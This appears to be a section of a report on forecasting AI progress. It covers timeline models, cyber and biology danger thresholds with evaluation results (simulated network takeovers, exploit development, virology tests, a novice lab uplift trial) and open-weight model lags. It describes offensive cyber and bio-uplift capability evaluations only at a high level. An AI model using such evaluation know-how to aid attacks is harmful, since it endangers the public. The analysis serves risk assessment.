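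The reasoning behind their model may still be right. If progress comes from a series of separate advances, each with limited gains, growth stays steady only if new advances keep arriving. A curve fitted to past horizons can't show whether they will.

### One parameter and two decades

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, but according to METR's Kwa, changing d alone can move its date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Lifland's median for d is 0.92. He rejects 0.7, partly because it fits past horizons poorly, but the reanalysis of METR's data suggests that past horizons aren't enough to distinguish values near 0.92 from 1. The choice within that range therefore depends mainly on arguments about long tasks.

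Kwa's simpler model has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon. It predicts the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v × ln(effective compute / compute needed to automate half))

σ is the S-shaped function from earlier sections, and v measures how readily better AI turns into more automation. The model assumes that people remain the bottleneck on whatever AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the effect of human labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

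A rough calculation gives a similar date. Kwa assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Raising f from the middle of that range to 99%, with a mid-range v, takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, this takes 5.7 years, until September 2031. The two ends of Kwa's range for v give dates of early 2029 and mid-2034. His full model also includes faster research from automation, slower growth in compute and diminishing returns, whose effects partly cancel out.

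Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stops or someone deliberately slows it. That conclusion is too confident for a model that took about 15 hours to build and whose parameters are, in his words, "basically educated guesses". He also expects that nobody can backtest the model, since AI did little of the research before 2025. He based it on the AI Futures Model, so the two models' similar dates are not independent confirmation. But they show that a model can predict a date in the early 2030s without assuming that time horizons grow superexponentially.

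The AI Futures Project mentions another check, which extrapolates revenue instead of time horizons. Leading AI companies had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and it was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. No industry has ever kept growing that fast, and nobody knows what revenue would indicate AGI, so this is much weaker evidence than a measured capability.

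### How AI 2027 and its authors' forecasts have fared

March 2027 was never the authors' median for a superhuman coder. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had tried to write down what they thought most likely on the main questions, but he left open whether this meant the median or the mode for dates. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* states that when the scenario came out, 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and their medians were somewhat later. A distribution with a long tail of late dates can easily have a mode several years before its median.

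| | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025, automated coder | about 2029 | mid-2032 |

With Lifland's parameters, his new model gave late 2030 for the automated coder, and he added a year and a half to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept his version's median but widened the range. With a constant doubling time, his date would have been 2034, or 2030 if the recent pace of about four months per doubling continued.

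Successive gradings of AI 2027 against events put real progress at about 65%, then 75%, then 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario allows 23 months from its publication to the superhuman coder. The milestone would come in about March 2028 at 65% of that pace, in late 2027 at 75%, and between May and December 2027 at 70% to 90%. These dates are probably too early, because the scenario relies on AI speeding up research during its later months. If that speed-up is smaller than AI 2027 assumed in 2025, as its authors' newer model implies, progress will fall further behind the scenario.

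In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought growth in horizons was more likely than not to slow within a year or two, because he expected the boost from reinforcement learning to fade. He said he would move his dates earlier if horizons kept growing at the same pace. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, and the figure reported in November was even shorter. By his criterion, the evidence from 2026 favours earlier dates.

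The reported values for GPT-6 Astra are a 40-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time. At a constant pace, the horizon would reach three working years in November 2028, or in April 2028 if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If an automated coder needs a horizon of 125 years, the dates become June 2030 at a constant pace and November 2028 with the shorter doublings. These are 50% horizons, and requiring 80% reliability could add roughly 8 to 12 months at a constant pace. The calculation leaves out feedback and any slowdown in the growth of computing power.

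### Why an expert panel gives 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The experts' median year for AGI was 2050, about 18 years after Lifland's median for the automated coder. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

The panel's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas an automated coder replaces one kind of worker at one kind of company. The AI Futures Project places its closest equivalent to the panel's AGI, a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, between the automated coder and superintelligence. Lifland gives a 60% chance that superintelligence will follow the automated coder within three years, which suggests that the difference in definition explains only about three of the 18 years.

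The definition could explain much more of the gap for someone who expects slower progress after the automated coder. A panel member could accept 2032 for the automated coder and still answer 2050 for AGI if they thought automating code would do little to help automate law, medicine or management. How much of the gap comes from definitions depends on how quickly automated coding would lead to more general abilities, which is one of the main disagreements.

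The panel's median is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it had arrived by then. Without that condition, the median date would be roughly the 62nd percentile of the conditional forecast, which is later than 2050. The disagreement is therefore somewhat larger than 18 years, although Lifland's own range extends well past 2050.

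## Danger thresholds in cyber attack and biology

Unlike the arrival of an automated coder, some capability thresholds carry obligations for AI companies. A safety framework is a company's written policy on dangerous capabilities. It describes levels of capability and the safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a model that reaches them. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It has a High and a Critical level in several areas, including cyber attack and biology.

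| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |
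| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people |

None of these definitions includes a score, so a forecaster can't tell from them alone when a model will qualify. OpenAI has to choose tests and decide what the results mean. Researchers have measured a rate of progress for cyber attack, but not for biology.

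### How OpenAI decides that a model has reached a level

On 5 February 2026, the coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber attack. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), explains the decision.

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding serious flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tests each skill with a different benchmark. Capture-the-flag challenges test whether a model can find flaws by having it break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cyber Range tests whether the model can run a full attack, in several stages, on a set of simulated networks. CVE-Bench measures how consistently the model finds and exploits real flaws in web applications.

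Each benchmark has a passing mark, which OpenAI calls a canary threshold. A model must pass all three to count as High, but a model that passes may still fall short of High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for instance, lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it was High but couldn't rule this out, so it applied the safeguards for that level.

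The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had come close. The two models did equally well on capture-the-flag challenges, and the CVE-Bench score rose only from 87% to 90%. GPT-5.3-Codex improved more on Cyber Range, passing 12 of 15 scenarios compared with its predecessor's eight. A model passes a scenario if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The pass rate therefore shows what a model can sometimes do but is a poor measure of its reliability, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench.

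Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, also ran a harder set of multi-stage scenarios, and the model completed none of them. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as a precaution that reaching a canary, or early-warning, threshold may trigger.

Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits" High, although the company's own announcement said it lacked definitive evidence of this. Forecasters have to distinguish between a developer applying the label and a model gaining the capability. The date of the label is public, but a model may have gained the capability earlier, or may still lack it when the label is applied.

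### The doubling time of cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calculates 80% time horizons from its own suite of cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. The tasks run in self-contained setups and cover skills such as analysing programs and attacking web applications. AISI has timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

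AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports two estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks AI can complete autonomously is doubling. The November 2025 estimate was every 8 months. The February 2026 estimate was every 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both performed well above the two trends.

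By a rough calculation, capabilities grew faster than either trend implied. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there requires 4.9 doublings. That would take until January 2029 at 8 months per doubling, or until around the end of August 2027 at 4.7 months. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview had succeeded in every attempt at all six tasks in the suite that take an expert eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 had succeeded in every attempt at five of them.

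Six tasks are too few to prove that the 80% horizon had passed eight hours. If the model's true success rate on such tasks were only 61%, it would still solve all six about 5% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 may also have been below the trend line, and a starting level twice as high would bring the faster trend's date forward by 4.7 months. Even so, the result came so much earlier than both dates that neither doubling time was a good predictor of progress over the next few months.

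AISI doesn't know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it may be unable to find out with its suite, whose longest task takes 12 hours. To keep scores comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the limit also means that the results understate what the models can do, and an attacker with a larger budget could exceed it.

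METR's software results offer some outside support for the February estimate. When AISI applied the 80% standard to them, it found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The two suites have different tasks but test many of the same models, so an unusually good year for model releases would affect both results.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Short tasks test skills separately, but a real attack combines dozens of steps, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

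In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. The results on AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of improvement, because the first version couldn't complete it and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. The two versions also share a name, which complicates using a model's release date as a data point.

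AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Both levels in OpenAI's framework refer to hardened targets, so finishing the 32 steps doesn't show that a model has reached either.

People also disagreed about how large a jump Mythos Preview was. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. According to Epoch AI, sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The benchmark results fit AISI's finding that two developers had moved above the trend at about the same time. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about capability, because it also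 depends on safeguards, what potential attackers choose to do and how defenders respond.

### From High to Critical in seven months

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

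OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then had the model look for flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and developed working exploits.

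This is more direct evidence than the canary thresholds gave in February, because the tests used real software and the model could not have memorised flaws that nobody had found. Deciding whether the model met the definition still took some judgement. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's post describes expert tests on one browser and one operating system.

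The clearest warning that models were approaching the High threshold came from OpenAI's own tests. According to TechInformed, the best capture-the-flag score rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a few months, and OpenAI began planning as if each new model could reach High. In the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future", and it applied the High label about three months later. OpenAI could give this warning because it had chosen tests for the threshold and knew what its next models could do.

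AISI's trend showed governments that cyber capability was growing quickly, which is a good reason to repair weak systems early. But it couldn't have predicted the September label. In the seven months between the two labels, the length of the tasks models could complete would have grown 1.8-fold at the November rate and 2.8-fold at the February rate. Nobody had stated how long a task a Critical model must be able to complete, so neither figure could show whether a model would reach that level. If one analyst assumed it required an 80% horizon of 8 hours and another assumed 80 hours, their predicted dates for reaching the Critical level would differ by almost 16 months at the faster rate and 27 months at the slower one. AISI says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

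For people outside OpenAI, the specific public warning about Critical came 25 days before the company confirmed it and 27 days before Astra's release.

### Written tests in biology

Testers could check Astra's cyber capability by giving it real software to attack in an isolated environment. Nobody can responsibly check whether a novice with AI help could make a dangerous pathogen, so researchers use substitutes. The cheapest are written tests of what a model knows. In more realistic studies, people without training write a laboratory plan with or without AI, and experts judge it. Laboratory trials are the most realistic. Novices carry out safe stand-in tasks under supervision, and researchers measure uplift, the difference that AI help makes.

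OpenAI bases its High level in biology mainly on four written tests of laboratory problem-solving, along with outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. The tests' passing marks are based on how well human experts did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results.

| Test | Passing mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
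| ProtocolQA (errors in published methods) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished methods) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. On the third test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and declined another 16, so it exceeded the mark only because of this rule.

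Astra passed three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High. This rule is stricter than the one for cyber attack, where failing one of three benchmarks kept earlier models below High. OpenAI also thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, which would make them of little use for measuring the rate of progress.

The four tests for the Critical level in biology are newer, and Astra passed none of them. In each, a model must predict the results of unpublished experiments. On one test, the score rose from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.40 for Astra, and two more gains of that size would reach the passing mark of 0.60. On another test with the same passing mark, Sol scored 0.529 and Astra 0.528, so the linear formula would give no crossing date. Both tests are meant to represent the same dangerous capability. OpenAI calls its passing marks preliminary and expects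 to change them.

### A virology forecast that was years too late

The virology test in the table is the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on this test until after 2030.

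The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most participants were therefore wrong by more than five years, even though the question had a precise test and a known human score.

The experts also estimated how dangerous such a result would be. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. If AI matched the top team, the estimate rose to 1.5%. If a high score on the test means that AI gives people substantial practical help, then by the experts' own estimates the risk had already risen fivefold, an increase they had not expected until the 2030s.

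### The novice laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that link directly. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without instruction on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

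The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse, and only limited evidence that it didn't help, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

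AI appeared more helpful when the researchers measured partial progress. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It still makes a very large average effect unlikely for the models and users in the trial.

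Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* before the results were known. These forecasters expected much more uplift than the results showed.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
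| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most experts in the earlier study underestimated how soon AI would do well on the written test, while most forecasters in this one overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The two groups were different, but their errors together suggest that a general view of AI as strong or weak isn't enough to predict either result. Even virologists found it hard to judge how AI's ability to answer questions related to its ability to help a beginner.

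Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons for the weak link. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. On one task, models often gave incorrect sequences and materials, and people with AI requested the right materials no more often than people without it. Much laboratory skill is also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more didn't do better on the cell-growing task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

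The trial could overstate or understate the real danger. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, so real attempts would be harder. On the other hand, they couldn't study between sessions, and a determined person could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Other evidence is more worrying. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's first trends report found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. This is compatible with a small effect on finished laboratory work, since a good plan removes only one of the obstacles.

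No public trial of similar size appears to have tested 2026 models. After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that repeating the trial would give a success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. OpenAI still relied on written tests and earlier laboratory studies for its decision on Astra in September 2026.

### Why progress on a test doesn't date the danger

The linear formula needs a target on the same scale as the measurements. When a test stands in for something else, the formula becomes:

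time left = (score at which the real threshold is crossed − current score) / rate

Researchers can measure a model's current test score and how fast scores are rising. To estimate the score at which a danger threshold would be crossed, they also need to know how scores correspond to real effects, which requires several measurements of both. Biology has many scores from written tests but only one large trial. Researchers can't tell from one trial how uplift, the improvement people get from using a model, changes as scores rise. Models had already passed expert level on the written tests when the trial found little effect.

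A second trial of the same size would probably not detect a rise to the 11% that forecasters expect for 2030. Even if it found exactly 11%, the difference from 5.2% would be 5.8 points, with a standard error of about 4.4, so chance could explain it. If 11% were the true rate, such a trial would detect the increase only about one time in four. Measuring a rate of uplift would require much larger trials, or tasks that more novices can finish.

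Even experts' views of how test scores correspond to danger aren't stable. In the first study, the median expert thought the yearly risk of a major epidemic would be 1.5% once AI matched the top virology team. o3 had already matched it by the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet their median forecaster put the 2028 risk at 0.3%. The second survey had a different panel and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. But if the test score were as informative about danger as the first panel thought, the second panel's estimate should have been much higher.

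Cyber evidence is more conclusive than biology evidence because testers can go beyond proxies and test the capability itself. OpenAI had experts test Astra on real software, which let it move from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold" in 25 days. In biology, OpenAI first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as High in July 2025, and over a year later it was still applying the label as a precaution.

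### Acting before the evidence is complete

Developers act on uncertain evidence partly because safeguards take time to build and a release is hard to undo, especially once anyone can download a model of similar ability. Even an unlikely danger can justify safeguards. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated a 1.25% yearly risk of an epidemic if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. They estimated that the risk would fall to 0.4% if AI safeguards were protected against attempts to bypass them and companies that sell synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, these measures would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. A developer that saw only a 10% chance that its model had this ability would still have 85 expected deaths a year to weigh against the cost of the safeguards. These figures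 rest on experts' guesses, and part of the benefit comes from the screening, which AI companies don't control.

Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defending computer systems. Labels also become less informative if a company applies them too readily, and its staff and customers may stop taking them seriously.

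A precautionary label can be withdrawn. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion about Astra in biology. If a large trial with current models again found little uplift, OpenAI could decide that Astra had never reached the High threshold, and a forecaster who had recorded the label as a crossing would have to delete it from the data.

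## Identifying the key players and how far apart they are

OpenAI could restrict Astra's cyber abilities because it controls access to the model. If another developer publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download, nobody can restrict its use or withdraw it. People preparing for a dangerous capability therefore need to estimate two dates, when the first system will cross the threshold and when the first such system will be outside its developer's control. To estimate the time between those dates, they have to know which developer leads and how far behind the others are.

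### Who counts as a player

An organisation is a key player for a given capability if its decisions could affect when a system crosses a threshold, who can use that system, or when outsiders find out. Frontier developers determine when the first crossing happens, and close followers determine when models with the same capability become cheap or free to download. Suppliers of chips and data centres limit how fast both groups can train models, and governments can restrict those suppliers. Evaluators, such as METR and the UK's AISI, affect when the public learns of a crossing.

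These roles interact. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had allegedly delayed new models because it had less access to advanced chips. The US Department of Commerce had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Someone who followed only Z.ai's test scores might have attributed the delay to a research problem.

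### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

To rank developers, analysts need to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with the S-shaped curve described in the section on mathematics. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Ho and colleagues estimated these together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, so the method relies on models that were scored on several of the same benchmarks.

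Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A newer model scores 88% on that benchmark but 27% on a hard one, and the newest model scores 73% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, a score of 50% puts the old model level with the easy benchmark's difficulty, and 88% puts the newer model two units above it. The hard benchmark is one unit above the newer model, and the newest model is one unit above the hard benchmark. The newest model is therefore four units above the old one, although the two have no benchmark in common.

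The gap between models also depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put the newest model only three units above the old one. Researchers have to estimate real slopes from the data, so they need results from several models on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

A program begins with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The data can't determine the zero point, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses larger numbers, with GPT-5 at 150. One unit in the paper equals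 roughly 23 index points, so the paper's growth rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

The resulting scores have some predictive value outside the benchmarks. In a comparison with METR's time horizons, capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But a single score can't show what a model specialises in. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Assessments of coding and image analysis might therefore identify different leaders.

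### Reading a lag in months

On a chart of capability against time, the best score rises in steps, one each time a model sets a record. A follower's lag is the time between the leaders passing a score and the follower reaching it, shown on the chart as horizontal distance. The table lists the record-setting models from August 2025 to May 2026, with scores from Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Released | Index score | Days at the top |
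|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | still first on 28 May |

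On 20 April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6. The record had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when it rose from 150.0 to 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind in time (the horizontal lag) and 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro in score (the vertical gap). Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro widened the vertical gap to 7.7 points, but the horizontal lag grew by only those three days.

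Analysts can also convert a vertical gap into months by dividing it by the rate of progress:

lag = gap in points / the leaders' points per year

The record rose 9.4 points in the 259 days covered by the table, or about 13 points a year. At that rate, a gap of 6.1 points equals 5.6 months and a gap of 7.7 points equals seven months. If the leaders were improving twice as fast, the same gap would equal half as many months. A statement that a developer is "N months behind" therefore depends on an estimate of how fast the leaders are improving.

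How soon the follower will reach the leaders' current level depends on the follower's own speed, not on the lag. From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K2.6, open-weight models gained about 14 points a year, which would close a gap of 7.7 points in less than seven months. Measured from Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025, the rate was only about 8 points a year, and closing the gap would take almost a year. The leaders would also have improved by then.

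Small differences in score can greatly change the measured lag. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00. Under a strict rule, it hadn't matched GPT-5, so it was eight months behind. Another 0.06 points would have put it less than five months behind.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by allowing for uncertainty. It recalculates the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark scores, and treats an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. It repeats the comparison for each day of the period and averages the lags. From January to late May 2026, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months when the open-weight model was required to have a higher central score.

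The average vertical gap over the same months was 8 points. At 13 points a year, that equals more than seven months of progress, which is much closer to the strict estimate. Epoch AI's rule resolves uncertainty in the follower's favor, so a noisier index would produce a shorter lag even if the models were unchanged. The four-month figure is best read as the time until an open-weight model might plausibly have caught up.

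The same calculation shows how close the leading companies are. In late 2025, the top ten models in Ho and colleagues' analysis, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another. At 0.55 units a year, that gap is about four months of progress.

### Six lags for one model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its test results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also quotes Z.ai's claim about coding. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of cyber test. The independent analyst yaroslavvb used the general index from Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

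| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Z.ai's own claim | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | Two months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Cyber, US government | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, UK government | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Overall capability, US government | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
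| Attack on a simulated network, UK government | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

Much of this spread comes from the choice of tests. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions that is too saturated to show a gap. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers aim more at public ones. This is a reason to trust the longer lag estimates more.

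CAISI makes its overall estimates with a simpler version of the statistical model behind the Epoch index. This version gives each question a difficulty but no slope, and CAISI fits it to results from 35 AI systems on 15 benchmarks. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind on nine benchmarks, two of which the developers couldn't have trained on. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the same model was five months behind.

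AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 differ because a network attack requires a model to combine many skills in a long sequence. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task result, since it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan. AISI didn't tune its setup to the open-weight models, which may have made them look slightly weaker than they were.

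Estimates of the lag also depend on when it is measured. AISI and CAISI measure it on the day an open-weight model comes out, when the lag is shortest. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including days when the leaders move ahead and the followers release nothing.

The estimates differ on whether followers are catching up. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months was down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. But the lag on the general index had grown to four months, from Epoch AI's earlier average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind.

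Large jumps by the leaders may explain why the cyber lag looked longer in October. If Epoch AI counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the level closed models had reached in January or February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 raised the frontier in April. After a large jump, a follower's lag grows by a day each day until the follower catches up to the new level, and then the lag falls suddenly.

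Some widely reported gaps measure differences in benchmark scores rather than time. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model was 3% behind the best US model on the LiveBench benchmark in October 2026, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) describes this gap as a record low. On the S-shaped curve, a fixed difference of half a logit produces a gap of 12 points when the weaker model scores 50%, but only about 3 points when it scores 92%, so the gap can narrow without any change in relative ability. The 3% can't be converted into months without the dates on which US models first scored 81.1.

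A comparison can also leave out the leader. In November 2026, the security company A Security had seven models search web applications that each contained 14 planted flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, finding 93% (13 flaws) in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both found 86% (12 flaws). The test included no Anthropic models and showed only that the Chinese models were competitive with the five closed models tested.

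### The newest government test of a Chinese model

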